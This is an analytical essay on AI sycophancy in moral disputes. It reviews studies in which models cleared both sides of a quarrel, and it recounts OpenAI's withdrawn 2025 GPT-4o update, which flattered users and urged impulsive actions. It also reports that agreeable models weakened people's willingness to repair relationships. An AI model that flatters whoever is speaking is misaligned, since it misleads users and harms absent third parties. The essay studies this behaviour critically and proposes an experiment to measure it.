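An assistant that legitimately adapts to a viewpoint should disclose whose viewpoint it has taken and be able to defend its answer to the person on the other side of the dispute.

Suppose the father asks whether it is wrong not to tell his son. The assistant might answer that his clinic treats such matters as confidential and that it follows the clinic's rule. That answer makes clear which viewpoint the assistant is taking, and it could give the son the same reason. If the assistant instead tells the father that he has done nothing wrong and later tells the son that his father owed him the truth, it could not defend either answer to the other man.

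An assistant can defend its answers even if it argues different cases for different people. A lawyer would have argued the opposite if the other side had hired her, and she can defend this to her opponent because everyone in court knows whom she represents and the opponent can have a lawyer too. An assistant that told the father "I'm presenting your side, and your son would put it differently" would be in a similar position, except that the son may have no advocate.

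The two questions test for different faults. An assistant could openly say that it agrees with whoever is speaking, but the only reason it could give the son for what it told his father is that his father was the one asking. Another assistant could apply the son's norms to the whole household and defend them well when challenged, without ever telling the father that it uses them. Confidentiality complicates the second question because the assistant can't repeat the father's words to his son. It can still defend its rule of keeping confidences without revealing whether it holds any.

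To test for sycophancy, researchers have to present the same dispute to the system from each side and compare its answers. Asking the system whether it would defend its answer doesn't help, because a sycophantic system will reassure whoever asks.

### Both sides of 1,591 quarrels

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The forum had sided with the poster in every case. GPT-4o retold each story from the other party's point of view, and 11 models were then asked to judge each version with only "at fault" or "not at fault".

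On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the quarrels. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the smallest Llama model. When the models could answer at length, they accepted both parties' framing of events in 76% of the pairs.

The low scores may not reflect flattery. Clearing both parties is inconsistent only if one of them must be to blame, and the models could not answer that nobody was. A model that ignored who was speaking but judged one quarrel in five to be nobody's fault would score 20%, about the same as GPT-5. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give 25%. This explanation can't account for rates of 60% or more, because the forum's users could have blamed nobody but blamed the other party.

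The retold stories were also faulty. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week project, found that 52% of them had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate of flattery by 13 percentage points, so some of the apparent flattery was a response to different facts, but the rate remained substantial.

### Whether the effect has shrunk

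Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models in April and May 2026, using 1,000 of these pairs. They tested each model through the developer programming interface (API) and the consumer app. The table gives the share of quarrels in which a model cleared both parties.

| Company | Earlier model, API | 2026 model, API | 2026 model, app |
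|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 22% | ChatGPT-5.3: 20% | 45% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 15% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 22% | 38% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Flash: 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 65% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 82% | 43% |

The effect has not clearly shrunk. OpenAI's models improved a lot between GPT-4o and GPT-5 but hardly at all after that. Across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the average API rate went from 17% to 18%, and DeepSeek's rose. The two studies used different samples, so small changes mean little. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as its default model while Klem and Peters were still collecting data, so the figures don't describe the newest systems.

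The gap between API and app is more worrying. Three of the four models cleared both parties much more often in the app, which is where most people would ask about a quarrel. Companies add instructions and other features to their apps that users don't see, and any of these might be responsible, but the study can't show which. DeepSeek's app instead cleared both parties less often. Klem and Peters suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may have played a part, but this seems doubtful, because the company's API version had the highest rate of all.

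The both-sides verdicts needed no judge, but an AI judge scored softer forms of sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings. Those scores are less reliable because the judge agreed poorly with human raters. It rated 53% of a sample of responses as accepting the user's framing, while two people put the figure at 31% and 36%.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments on people who receive this kind of support. In the first, 804 people read about a quarrel in which the forum had blamed the narrator, then read an AI reply that sided with either the narrator or the forum, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with an AI set up to be either sycophantic or not.

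On seven-point scales, people who got the sycophantic AI rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 points in the first experiment and 1.04 in the second. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. The second experiment was more realistic, so its smaller effects are probably the better guide. Even these come from people's own ratings rather than their observed behaviour. Both experiments compared the sycophantic AI with a critical one. Part of the gap may exist because the critical AI made people more contrite than they would have been on their own.

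In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective, which may explain the result. An assistant that adopts the father's viewpoint need not ignore his son's, since it can apply the father's norms and still tell him what his son is afraid of.

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic AI's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The person harmed by the flattery is usually outside the conversation and gives no rating.

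### The GPT-4o update

Ratings like these feed back into training. In the *ELEPHANT* study, Cheng and colleagues examined datasets in which people chose the better of two replies to requests for advice. Validating language appeared in 38% of the preferred replies and 33% of the rejected ones. Training that rewards preferred replies can amplify this small difference.

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

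Nobody at OpenAI had decided that the model's norms should follow the user's viewpoint. Its published rules prohibited sycophancy, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). The episode is therefore a problem for defenders of uniform norms too, because a single written rule didn't stop the model's behaviour from drifting towards the user's viewpoint. It counts against training on approval and against any scheme whose norms nobody checks after release. It is much weaker evidence against a system that openly applies a viewpoint the user has chosen.

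### One dilemma, told differently

A system that deliberately adapts to viewpoints should change its verdict when the viewpoint changes, but not when only the wording does. Current evidence suggests that language models are poor at keeping their verdicts the same when a question is reworded.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from the same forum and had a model rewrite them without changing the underlying conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged every version. Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is within the range of the models' disagreement with themselves when asked the same question again, which was 4% to 13%. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%.

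These versions changed only the voice and kept the narrator's account rather than switching to the opponent's side, so a flipped verdict can't count as adaptation to someone's values. It often isn't flattery either. When the researchers added a sentence in which the narrator defended himself, the models often blamed him more. Part of the effect may come from removing the forum's jargon, which signals what kind of verdict to give. The format of the question mattered even more. Across three ways of asking, such as requesting the explanation before the verdict, a model gave the same verdict to the same story only 35.7% of the time.

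Models take sides when told to. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o and LLaMA-4-Maverick judged dilemmas from the viewpoints of an outsider, the narrator and the narrator's opponent. Higher scores meant less blame for the narrator. GPT-4o averaged 2.72 as an outsider, 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the opponent, and LLaMA-4-Maverick averaged 2.71, 3.83 and 2.28. Steerable models are meant to do this, and whoever wrote the instruction knows which viewpoint produced the score. It becomes a problem if, for example, a son writes the instruction and his father reads the answer without knowing which viewpoint the model was told to take.

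A model's judgment of a case may also differ from what it would do itself. *ABHBench* (2026) casts models as an android that must decide whether to shoot, and some models decided differently when the same scenes were rewritten in the third person. So a maker who asks its system what a care assistant *should* do about a missed dose can't assume that the system will do the same when it is the assistant in the father's kitchen.

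### The language of the conversation

Suppose the father speaks Chinese to the assistant and his son speaks English. A defender of community norms can't assume that each language will bring the right customs with it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 openly available models in six languages and found little evidence that this happens. Changing the language changed many verdicts, but the models didn't apply moral ideas specific to the community that speaks it. They generally matched human judgments best in English, even when people had given those judgments in another language.

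Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the language of a dilemma separately from the language a model reasoned in, for example by giving it a dilemma in English and having it reason in Chinese. Across 13 models, the language of the reasoning accounted for about twice as much variation as the language of the dilemma. A maker could probably remove much of the difference between father and son by having the assistant reason in one language for both, but it would have to decide whose language to use.

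Nobody chose this kind of dependence, and the father has no way to notice it, so it fails the disclosure question. It shows that speaking to a model in his language is a bad way to apply his community's norms, but not that an assistant should ignore those norms.

### Where a fixed answer fails people

Training a system to resist users has drawbacks too. When Cheng and colleagues instructed models to be less validating, less indirect and so on, the models stopped affirming people even when it was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't get them to tell the cases apart. With that wording, GPT-4o validated people who asked for general advice 71 percentage points more often than human advisers did, up from 56, but challenged their framing far more often than humans do. A frightened man who asks whether it is normal to dread his tablets needs some reassurance, and a system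 that has learned to withhold it will serve him badly.

The researchers had more success when they told GPT-4o to generate two opposite perspectives, which made it accept the user's framing less often. On posts where the forum had blamed the poster, GPT-4o had accepted the framing 34 points more often than human replies did, and this instruction cut the gap to 16. Openly taking more than one viewpoint can therefore reduce flattery, though Cheng and colleagues warn that people may not want two opposing answers on a sensitive subject.

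After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users from every culture. In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Hannah Rose Kirk and her co-authors had already proposed letting users personalise models within limits. They expected personalised models to be more efficient to use, give people more control and include people poorly served by a default designed for the majority. They also listed risks, including over-reliance, loss of privacy and social polarisation. In their framework, governments set limits that nobody can change, the companies that provide models add their own, and users adjust the rest.

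In the household, one sensible limit on personalisation is where somebody else bears the consequences. The father can reasonably set the assistant to be blunt or gentle, and to give his independence a lot of weight when he asks for advice about his own day. He has a much weaker claim to personalise its verdict on whether his son behaved badly, and no claim to personalise the log, which the nurse relies on as a record of fact.

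Some variation also reflects facts that should matter, such as when only the father mentions that his doctor approved a lower dose. A good adviser would then add that it has heard only one side. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a way to study such variation, which starts from a dilemma in which someone could break a rule and adds the harm that breaking it would prevent, more emotional wording, or a close relationship between the people involved. Most people would want the prevented harm to affect the verdict. Emotional wording shouldn't affect it unless it conveys how badly someone is suffering. The effect of closeness is disputed, because the positions on AI norms disagree partly about whether a son's relationship to his father changes what others owe him.

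### Which findings count against adaptation itself

Most of these results concern dependence on perspective that nobody disclosed. In the both-sides test, no model told a user that the other party would have received the same support, and people in the repair experiments didn't know that researchers had set up their AI to agree with them. The language effects are hidden even from the models' makers. Someone who favours open, role-based advocacy can accept all of this evidence and ask only for better labelling.

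Two findings go further and count against letting the user's viewpoint govern verdicts about other people, even openly. First, people prefer an AI that agrees with them, so if users may choose the viewpoint, many will knowingly choose the flattering one. Disclosure tells the father that he is hearing his own side, but the son still gets no apology. Second, agreement seems to work partly by dropping the absent person from the conversation, and a label saying "from your point of view" might not bring that person back. Neither finding counts against letting the user's viewpoint govern advice about the user's own affairs.

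The accountability argument for uniform norms is independent of all this evidence, and would still apply if every user welcomed the shifts.

### An experiment to separate open from hidden adaptation

None of these studies compared disclosed with undisclosed adaptation in the same quarrel. An experiment could do so by recruiting both people involved in a real conflict, with their consent to exchange the advice they receive at the end. Researchers would assign each pair at random to one of four groups:

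- **Fixed norm.** The assistant applies one published norm and gives both people the same verdict.
- **Open adaptation.** The assistant takes each person's viewpoint, tells them so, and adds that the other person would hear a different answer.
- **Hidden adaptation.** The assistant gives the same advice as in the open group, without those statements.
- **No assistant.** Each person writes about the conflict alone.

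The fixed norm should come in at least two versions, perhaps one that favours privacy and one that favours telling relatives, because otherwise a poor result might only reflect a poor choice of norm. Participants would have to agree beforehand that they might not be told how their assistant worked, and the researchers would have to tell them afterwards.

The researchers would measure each person's willingness to repair the relationship, and a month later ask the other person whether any repair had happened. To measure the answer to the test's second question, they would also show everyone the advice their opponent received and ask whether they still trusted the assistant.

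If the open group did about as well as the fixed-norm group and the hidden group did worse, the problem would be concealment. If the open and hidden groups did equally badly, the problem would be adapting verdicts to the speaker, and disclosure would not fix it. In the live-chat experiment, sycophancy lowered willingness to repair by 0.49 points. If disclosure halved that effect and people's answers varied as much as they did there, researchers would need roughly 950 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the two people in a quarrel tend to answer alike. They should also ask participants whose viewpoint the assistant took. If people in the open group can't remember, the disclosure didn't register with them, and the study can't show whether disclosure helps.
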